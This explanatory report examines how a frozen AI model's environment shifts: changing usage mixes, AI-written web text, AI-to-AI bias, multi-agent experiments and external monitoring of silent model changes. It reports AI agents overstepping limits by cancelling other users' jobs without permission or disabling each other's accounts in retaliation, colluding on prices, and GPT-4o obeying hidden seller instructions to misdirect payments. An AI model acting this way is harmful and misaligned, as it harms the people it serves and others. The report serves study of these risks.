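In Chatterji and colleagues' study, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from users who gave their age. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages sent by people over 35 has since risen in almost every country, including by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia in the year to mid-2026.

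ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since 2023, and over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Requests also vary by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that health and wellness were a major part of personal use in all four. Religious questions were prominent in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. Only 18.5% of the Indian conversations concerned work. A test that matched the worldwide mix would therefore match few individual countries well.

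### Coding and tasks handed over whole

Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help on ChatGPT fell because programmers moved to code editors and coding agents, which their study doesn't cover. Anthropic's records, which cover both chat and API use, support this explanation. On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, according to Anthropic (2026). Over the last three months of that period, they rose from 44% to 46% of requests through the API, which lets customers' software use Claude directly.

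By February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code had grown to a large share of that API traffic. It splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic (2026) labels each as a separate task. Some of the apparent growth in coding may therefore come from this splitting rather than from greater demand for code.

On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anyone who planned for November by extrapolating from the first two figures would have expected too many of these conversations.

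People delegate more to an agent than to a chatbot, even for the same kind of task. In June 2026, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat products. About two thirds of the difference came from users delegating more on the same kinds of task. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products and a single prompt in Claude Code. With a single prompt, the user has fewer chances to notice a false statement before publishing the post.

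Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the outside groups that used Anthropic's data, found that in more than half of Claude conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo.

### Advice and companionship

Provider records make companionship look rare. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the ChatGPT messages they studied were about relationships and personal reflection. Surveys give much higher figures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

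These results are compatible because surveys count people and provider records count messages. Suppose ten people send 50 messages each, and seven of them ask for personal advice once. Then 70% of the people have asked for advice, but only 1.4% of the messages are requests for advice.

Young people seem to be turning to chatbots for emotional advice more often. RAND, a research institute, asked adolescents and young adults whether they used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share who said yes rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. In ChatGPT's records, the share of messages that expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything also grew, from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% a year later.

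### A hypothetical change of mix

The effect of such changes on a frozen model is easy to calculate. In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 0.1% of drafting requests, 1% of coding requests and 3% of requests for personal advice. The mix of requests then shifts away from drafting.

| Request | Failure rate | Share before | Failures per 100,000 requests before | Share after | Failures per 100,000 requests after |
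|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 30% | 30 |
| Coding | 1% | 30% | 300 | 40% | 400 |
| Personal advice | 3% | 10% | 300 | 30% | 900 |
| All requests | | 100% | 660 (0.66%) | 100% | 1,330 (1.33%) |

The overall failure rate doubles with no change in the model. A programmer who uses it only for code still faces a 1% failure rate. This is covariate shift, and a provider could have calculated the new rate from usage records, without new tests, if it had separate test results for each kind of request rather than only the overall figure of 0.66%.

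The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same, which is doubtful over long periods. Coding requests in 2028, for example, may be much harder than those in 2026. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more explicit instructions about format.

A change in what people use a model for can also look like an improvement in the model. In late 2024, ChatGPT users' replies to its answers expressed satisfaction about three times as often as dissatisfaction, and by July 2025 the ratio was above four. The models had improved, but users had also moved away from technical help, where the ratio was 2.7, and toward expressing themselves, where it was above seven. Requests involving images also grew, though, and they had the lowest ratio, 1.7. Without the ratio for each topic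 in both periods, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better answers.

### The same request from a different person

Two people can type the same words and need different answers. A healthy adult who asks how to lose five kilograms in a month might get a strict but safe diet plan. The same plan could seriously harm a teenager with an eating disorder. If neither mentions age or health, the model can't tell them apart. These missing facts are omitted variables of the kind Lin and colleagues studied.

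Users also differ in how well they catch mistakes, so the same error can harm some more than others. A lawyer who receives an invented court case may look it up and discard it, while a tenant fighting an eviction may cite it in a letter to the judge.

There is some evidence that results depend on the user. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, country and type of use. Experienced users may write better prompts. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people with poor results may have quit before six months. If experience causes part of the gap, an influx of new users would lower a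 frozen model's success rate even if their tasks were the same.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose the 3% failure rate for personal advice in the hypothetical example combines a rate of 1% for adults with 11% for teenagers, who send a fifth of these requests. If teenagers come to send half of them, the failure rate for advice doubles to 6%. With the topic shares still at 60/30/10, the overall rate rises from 0.66% to 0.96%, but a chart of topics would not change. Even before the shift, a teenager asking for advice faced a failure rate nearly 17 times the published average of 0.66%.

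### New models and features in the same months

All these records come from services that kept changing. Between its launch and mid-2025, ChatGPT ran on a series of models from GPT-3.5 to o3, and OpenAI also adjusted some models' weights and system prompts. The share of messages involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained a new image generator, and reached 7.8% in 2026 after another new generator was added. Much of that increase would not have happened with a frozen model that lacked these features.

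Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and memory that persists between chats, may explain why users delegated fewer whole tasks in late 2025. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. During that time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, many students had a winter break, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. The records can't show how much each contributed to these changes.

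Different models also attract different users. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai customers used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. If programmers switch to better models sooner than students do, coding will gradually become a smaller share of an older model's requests, even if no new people arrive and nobody's needs change.

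### Records for one pinned version

Usage records for a single pinned version, which customers request by an ID tied to fixed weights, would separate some of these causes. If the system prompt and features also stayed the same, changes in the mix of tasks would have to come from users or from the competing models available to them. The provider could learn more by grading a sample of answers in each category. If the overall failure rate rose while the rate for coding stayed steady, that would suggest the mix of tasks had changed. A rise in the rate for coding would suggest that the coding requests, the people sending them or the right answers had changed.

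None of the studies described here follows a single model version over many months. Anthropic's November 2025 sample came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it covers only a short period. A longer record should be feasible, because Anthropic can already sort conversations by model. It has compared Claude Code with its chat products using only conversations with Sonnet models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is using Anthropic's data to compare the time saved by different generations of Claude.

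A useful usage record would include the model ID, the date and settings of each request, and the model's answers to a fixed set of questions repeated throughout the period covered. The ID alone wouldn't be enough, because a model's answers can change while its ID stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a model's answers to moral questions in June and August under the same ID, and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one was exactly the same.

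## Evidence on inputs produced by other AI systems

Usage records mostly describe requests from people, but other AI systems now produce a growing part of what a model reads. For example, a shopping assistant whose weights have stayed the same since 2024 may now compare many product descriptions written by AI. When it asks a seller a question, the seller's AI agent may answer. Unlike a product description, that agent can react to what the assistant does.

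Neither change involves training. Researchers also worry about developers training new models on text from older ones, but that doesn't affect a frozen model, which receives AI-written text only as input.

### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) samples 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases dated January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in the last release, compared with very few before 2022. The share has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

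The main difficulty is telling whether a person or an AI wrote a page. Detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing, but they miss some AI text and flag some human text. As with the misuse filter, researchers can correct the estimated share of AI-written pages if they know how often each kind of error happens.

To estimate these error rates, Visokay and colleagues used text of known authorship and pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag must have been a false alarm. The rates varied a lot, and one of their two detectors caught only 15% of AI text in a test with languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

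A detector is itself a trained model, so it may miss more AI text as newer language models write differently. Visokay and colleagues allowed for some change in the error rates, but the collections of known text can't represent every later model. So the true share could be outside their range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

A detector accurate enough to estimate the share of texts written by AI can still be wrong about a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

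The share also varies by type of page. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites. It was highest (27.5%) on sites with few links from important sites and lowest (11.6%) on the most central sites. If a search tool mostly returns pages from well-connected sites, a model that uses it may read a smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

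Thomas and colleagues also found that AI-like text increased sharply in two collections of training data after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues describe an audit by Russell and colleagues (2026) that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even so, the AI share of all pages can keep rising as new articles join older ones.

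None of these figures measures how much online activity comes from agents, but a forecast for software gives a rough idea. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a February projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code alone would write more than 20% of public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026.

### Whether models favor AI-written text

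In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models favor items described by a language model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote competing descriptions. The same models then saw each pair of texts in both orders and chose which item to recommend. Thirteen research assistants also chose between human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written which.

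The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written version.

| Item described | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the AI text may simply have been better written and suggested a comparison with expert writers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over their abstracts. They also count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds people's.

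Better writing probably doesn't explain the models' preference for products, since models nearly always chose GPT-4's version and people usually didn't. It could explain part of the preference for papers and films, because people also tended to choose GPT-4's versions of those. Only six people judged each kind of item. The film summaries may also have differed in content, since the models wrote them from just the title and year.

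Both texts in a pair described the same item, so neither choice could harm the customer. In a real market, the preference would harm customers when the better product had the human-written description.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found little sign that models like their own writing best. It reanalyzed 21,828 choices that models made among texts. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often once the analysis accounted for how appealing each writer's text was to all the models and how much each model favored AI text in general. This difference could be due to chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data.

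Which model had written the text mattered much more. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only 55% to 76%. If sellers switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to write their product descriptions, an unchanged shopping assistant would probably choose those descriptions more often. A test that used GPT-3.5's descriptions would have underestimated the assistant's preference for AI text.

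The order of the two texts also had a large effect. In the median run among those that recorded which text came first, order alone decided the choice for 40% of items. The models saw both orders, so this doesn't favor either writer, but it pulls the averages toward 50% and can hide a strong preference.

How much such a preference distorts a market depends on how many sellers use AI. It can affect a choice only when one description is AI-written and the other is not. If AI writes 10% of descriptions, 18% of random pairs are mixed. At 50%, half the pairs are mixed, and at 90%, 18% are again. The same fixed preference could therefore distort more and more sales for several years and then fewer.

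It is less clear whether AI-written pages have an advantage in search. Żatuchin describes an experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) in which models favored their own passages when the prompt was about style, but not when they used retrieved passages to answer factual questions. In another, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) identified the web page features that AI search engines favor and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of these preferences. Neither result shows that a search engine ranks AI-written pages above equally good human-written ones. If a search engine did, the models using it would read a larger share of AI text than the web contains.

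### Agents that buy and sell

When AI agents deal with each other, the timing of their messages can matter as well as the content. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants shop for customers and AI agents sell for businesses. In one version, 100 customers want meals from 300 invented Mexican restaurants. Each assistant searches for restaurants, asks about details such as prices and parking, receives offers and pays for one.

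Assistants took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and they rarely chose the third. Yet the order of restaurants in the search results made almost no difference to the stronger models. A test that only gave an assistant a list of restaurants would not have shown the bias toward first offers, because it appeared when sellers replied one after another.

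A frozen assistant's habit of taking the first offer could become a bigger problem as sellers adopt faster agents. The habit does little harm if the best restaurants reply first, but it starts to cost customers money if a mediocre restaurant installs a faster agent. Bansal and colleagues' agents didn't learn from earlier sales, so the experiment doesn't show whether sellers would discover and exploit the habit.

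Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the total benefit to customers, measured as the value of suitable meals minus what they paid. The benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to reason as little as possible. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they found.

Some sellers in the simulation lied about awards or hid instructions for the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tricks, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest seller. The models' records in an honest market would not have revealed this difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

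### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal can also do worse together than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

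The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how a program balanced safety against cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. So even testing a team on one task was a poor guide to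 how it would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it when they did. Accounting for these three behaviors shrank the gap by 84% on the sepsis task, but by less on the news task.

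An agent that sticks to its assigned part may be following instructions, which is usually what a developer wants. When it works alone, its part is the whole program, so a test of one agent can't show what happens when nobody is responsible for the whole. Most teams came close to the single agent's results when the manager named one programmer as safety lead and wrote a document of safety requirements. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help.

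Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

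### Agents that work for different people

Many agents will meet other agents whose users have different goals. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving all users with separate agents that each served one user and could message each other. They used three settings, in which researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline, and urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

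The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents obtained. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
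| Budget for AI jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number of researchers sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16. The larger groups also had different jobs and budgets, so group size may not explain the whole drop.

GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A test with a single user can't detect this behavior, because there is nobody else's job to cancel. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same task without it, so a tester who looked only at the group's total score might have counted it as good coordination.

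In a fourth setting, assistants placed a group order for food or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the block.

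Better instructions also helped. In the clinic, telling agents to insist on a same-day appointment and to act on everything they heard raised the success of separate Opus 5 agents to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But these remedies require somebody who can set rules for all the agents, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person when the agents belong to strangers.

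Anthropic based another experiment on behavior it had seen in real deployment. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, initially unaware of the others. The agents soon mistook the others' work for sabotage and retaliated by stopping each other's processes and disabling accounts. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although sometimes only after one had locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended.

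### How fixed models can form a changing system

When agents interact repeatedly, each one's output becomes part of the others' input. The group's behavior can then change over time even if every model in it stays the same.

Suppose two shops have fixed pricing rules. Shop A charges 1% less than Shop B, and Shop B charges 20% more than Shop A. If the other shop's price is $20, A charges $19.80 and B charges $24, and neither price looks alarming. But if they keep responding to each other, prices rise by about 19% per round and are more than five times as high after ten rounds. If B's owner then adopts a rule that undercuts A by 1%, prices fall by about 2% per round. Shop A first raises its price and then lowers it, although its rule never changes.

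Anthropic observed a similar dependence when three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A test of one agent would have shown only that it tried to make a profit, as instructed.

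Copies of the same model are especially likely to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The matching names were harmless, but in another experiment, similar behavior overwhelmed a shared job queue with automatic requests. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. A frozen model could run into this problem just by becoming popular, because more of the agents it met would be copies of itself.

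*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why testing agents separately can't reveal such effects. Groups of nine agents shared a resource, and the researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In one condition, all the agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, their numbers differed. Across all 24 groups, the two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them.

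Groups of OpenAI's Sol agents completed an average of 7.25 out of eight jobs when the agents had different numbers, compared with 5.12 when they all had the same number. Yet the agents chose the most common option almost equally often in both conditions, 158 and 160 times out of 216. Testing each prompt on its own would have given the same results for both conditions. Different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku agents, which made the same choice regardless.

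The evidence on interacting agents comes almost entirely from simulations and staged tasks. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues cite two real incidents, one involving the AI platform Hugging Face and one in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. These incidents show that groups of agents can do harm, but they don't show whether the same model would have behaved better alone.

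These experiments also don't test one frozen model as the agents around it change. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, built each team from copies of a single model. A more direct test would put the same shopping assistant in a simulated market every year, with the sellers' agents that businesses were using at the time. Running it against the first year's agents as well would show how much of any change came from the newer agents.

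## Monitoring studies: has the model changed, or the world?

In a simulated market, researchers can hold a model fixed and change only the agents around it, but users of a live chatbot can't do this. If its answers seem worse than last month, users don't know whether the model, the system around it, or their own requests have changed.

In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had suddenly begun to respond to some tasks almost instantly, with much worse answers. The user suspected that OpenAI was sending requests to a smaller model, but had no way to check.

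### Why a chatbot may seem worse

The provider may have changed the weights. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that it was updating the model in Chat to be more reliable with facts and more focused, but the model kept its name. Such an update can involve new weights, new instructions or both, and users can't tell which from the name.

A new prompt or setting can also change a model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Faults in the serving software can also make answers worse, even if the weights and the prompt are right.

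Providers don't always announce changes to their models. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) point out in *You've Changed* that silent updates can force developers to rewrite the prompts their products depend on.

Other causes lie outside the provider's system. Users may be asking for different things, and usage records show that their requests do change. They may also expect more than before, or have noticed more of the model's limits. Some may be using a different model without realizing it. In an article on OpenAI's August update, The Decoder warned that many people assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT," although free users get a noticeably weaker model than paying ones. Someone who cancels a subscription could therefore see a decline even if OpenAI changed nothing.

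Finally, the apparent change could be chance. If a model gets a type of task right 80% of the time, it will fail three times in a row 0.8% of the time. Among a million people who each try three such tasks, about 8,000 will see only failures.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the first half of 2023, many users came to believe that GPT-4 had got worse, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. That summer, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove the users right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime, with instructions to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version usually just wrote "No." GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

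Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. The March version's written steps mostly didn't test the number. It listed the possible divisors and declared that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

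In a later version of their study, Chen and colleagues included composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. The 51% fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, since a model that always answers "composite" would score 50% if half the numbers were prime. The 84% is harder to explain this way. If the March version still recognized about 98% of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites, while a model that always answers "prime" would recognize none. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites without small factors, which are harder to recognize. The March version therefore probably had a modest skill that the June version didn't show, though the loss was far smaller than the original figures suggested.

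A model that doesn't show a capability may still have it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does under a particular prompt. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, but it might have done so if the instruction had been different.

The programming results show the difference better. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the code inside the marks was correct. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the answers automatically would break. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can harm users as much as a loss of capability.

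The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly also fell, from 21% in March to 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, it fell from 78% to 31%. But on visual puzzles, the March and June versions gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. Averaging the results across all these tasks would have hidden most of the changes.

The March and June versions were separate snapshots, which customers could request by date, so the study measured the effect of replacing one model with another, not drift in a frozen model. Customers who kept using the March snapshot avoided the change, but OpenAI maintained each snapshot for only a few months.

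### Ordinary variation from day to day

Before looking for the cause of a change in a service's scores, a tester needs to know how much they vary when nothing important has happened. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes repeatedly giving 16 models a set of about 100 small tasks, such as decoding a word or counting the clothes in a closet. A full run costs less than $50. In the second half of August 2026, no model's score steadily rose or fell, but the scores moved enough to change the rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 and lost to it on August 23 and 26.

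Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that changes by the providers may explain such swings, but chance could also explain many of them. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, and on a test of 100 questions, chance alone can give scores in that range a standard deviation of up to about four points. The same doubt applies to their most interesting observation, which comes from a trial run in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score slipped between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The timing suggests a link, but a slight drop on a short test is weak evidence for one.

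The time of day may also matter. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63, with no significant trend over the three months, but the scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles that accounted for about 20% of the variation. Together, the cycles could move the score by 0.14 from lowest point to highest.

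If the effect is real, the same snapshot could get different test results on a Tuesday afternoon and a Saturday night. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause, since a provider might save computing power at busy times by, for example, sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. They didn't observe the servers. They also used only one problem, so other tasks may not show the same cycles.

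The lack of a trend is expected when both the weights and the prompt are fixed. It is not evidence about whether GPT-4o was becoming less useful as the world changed, because a physics problem has the same answer in October as it did in August.

### Detecting a change from one token

Repeating a whole test every day costs money and gives noisy scores. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper signal in log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Some services report these values for the most likely tokens. The values can shift noticeably even if the answer stays the same.

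Their method sends a single letter, "x," and asks for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, because the servers process each request alongside other people's and may use different hardware. The method therefore compares averages over several requests. If ā_i is the average log-probability of token i, and there are n tokens, the difference between two periods is

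S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i(period 1) − ā_i(period 2)|

Suppose one token's average moves from −1.0 to −1.3 and another's from −2.0 to −1.9. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, the method uses a permutation test, which checks how often random splits of the requests give an S at least as large. Eliseev and Seleznev also used a permutation test for economic forecasts.

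Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, even though its prompt, "x", was unrelated to the training example. Using it for hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

They then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, every hour for more than four months. Across all endpoints, this added up to 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore used a stricter rule, comparing each 24-hour window with the next and flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

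This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. The rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. One of those 19 was the GPT-4o snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff tested. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since comparing whole days cancels out a daily cycle and the strict rule filters out small weekly cycles.

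Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Customers who use such a model through a provider, instead of running their own downloaded copy, depend on the provider to keep the same weights and run them the same way.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, so they remain only suspected. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the suspected changes was probably superficial. The tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which points to a small edit to the software that turns tokens into text.

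### Detecting a change from the text alone

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, a monitor can use only the text. Dima and colleagues told models apart by word choice, sentiment and other stylistic features, but they generated thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets with each OpenAI model they tested.

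*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only a few words to detect a change in a model. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The monitor sets the temperature as low as possible, so the model nearly always picks its first choice. An ordinary prompt then gives the same token every time, while a border input sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other.

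A small change to the model can break the tie between two tokens' scores. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one are e^(g/T) to 1. When g is 0, each token comes up half the time. If an update moves g to 0.01 and T is 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt, where g might be 2, the same update would have no visible effect.

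B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

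Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog contains an explanation for one of them: on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one, much as Google later did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A monitoring alarm doesn't always mean that a model's weights have changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which regularly sends 800 short requests and compares the meanings of the replies with those of an earlier set. When it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November 2025, the monitor compared several providers of the open model Kimi K2. The endpoint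 run by Moonshot, which made the model, was completely stable, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check.

In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a switch to a new model, new serving software or a compressed copy of the weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

All these methods are better at detecting a change than at showing whether it matters. A different first token after the letter "x" could come with a serious loss of quality or none at all. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running fuller tests when their cheap one detects a change. A provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and treat them differently, although it would risk its reputation if customers found out.

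### Serving faults in Claude, 2025

Monitoring a model from outside doesn't show why its behavior changed, so the best evidence about causes comes from providers' own investigations. In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that serve the model.

The first problem began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected, and some had many because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

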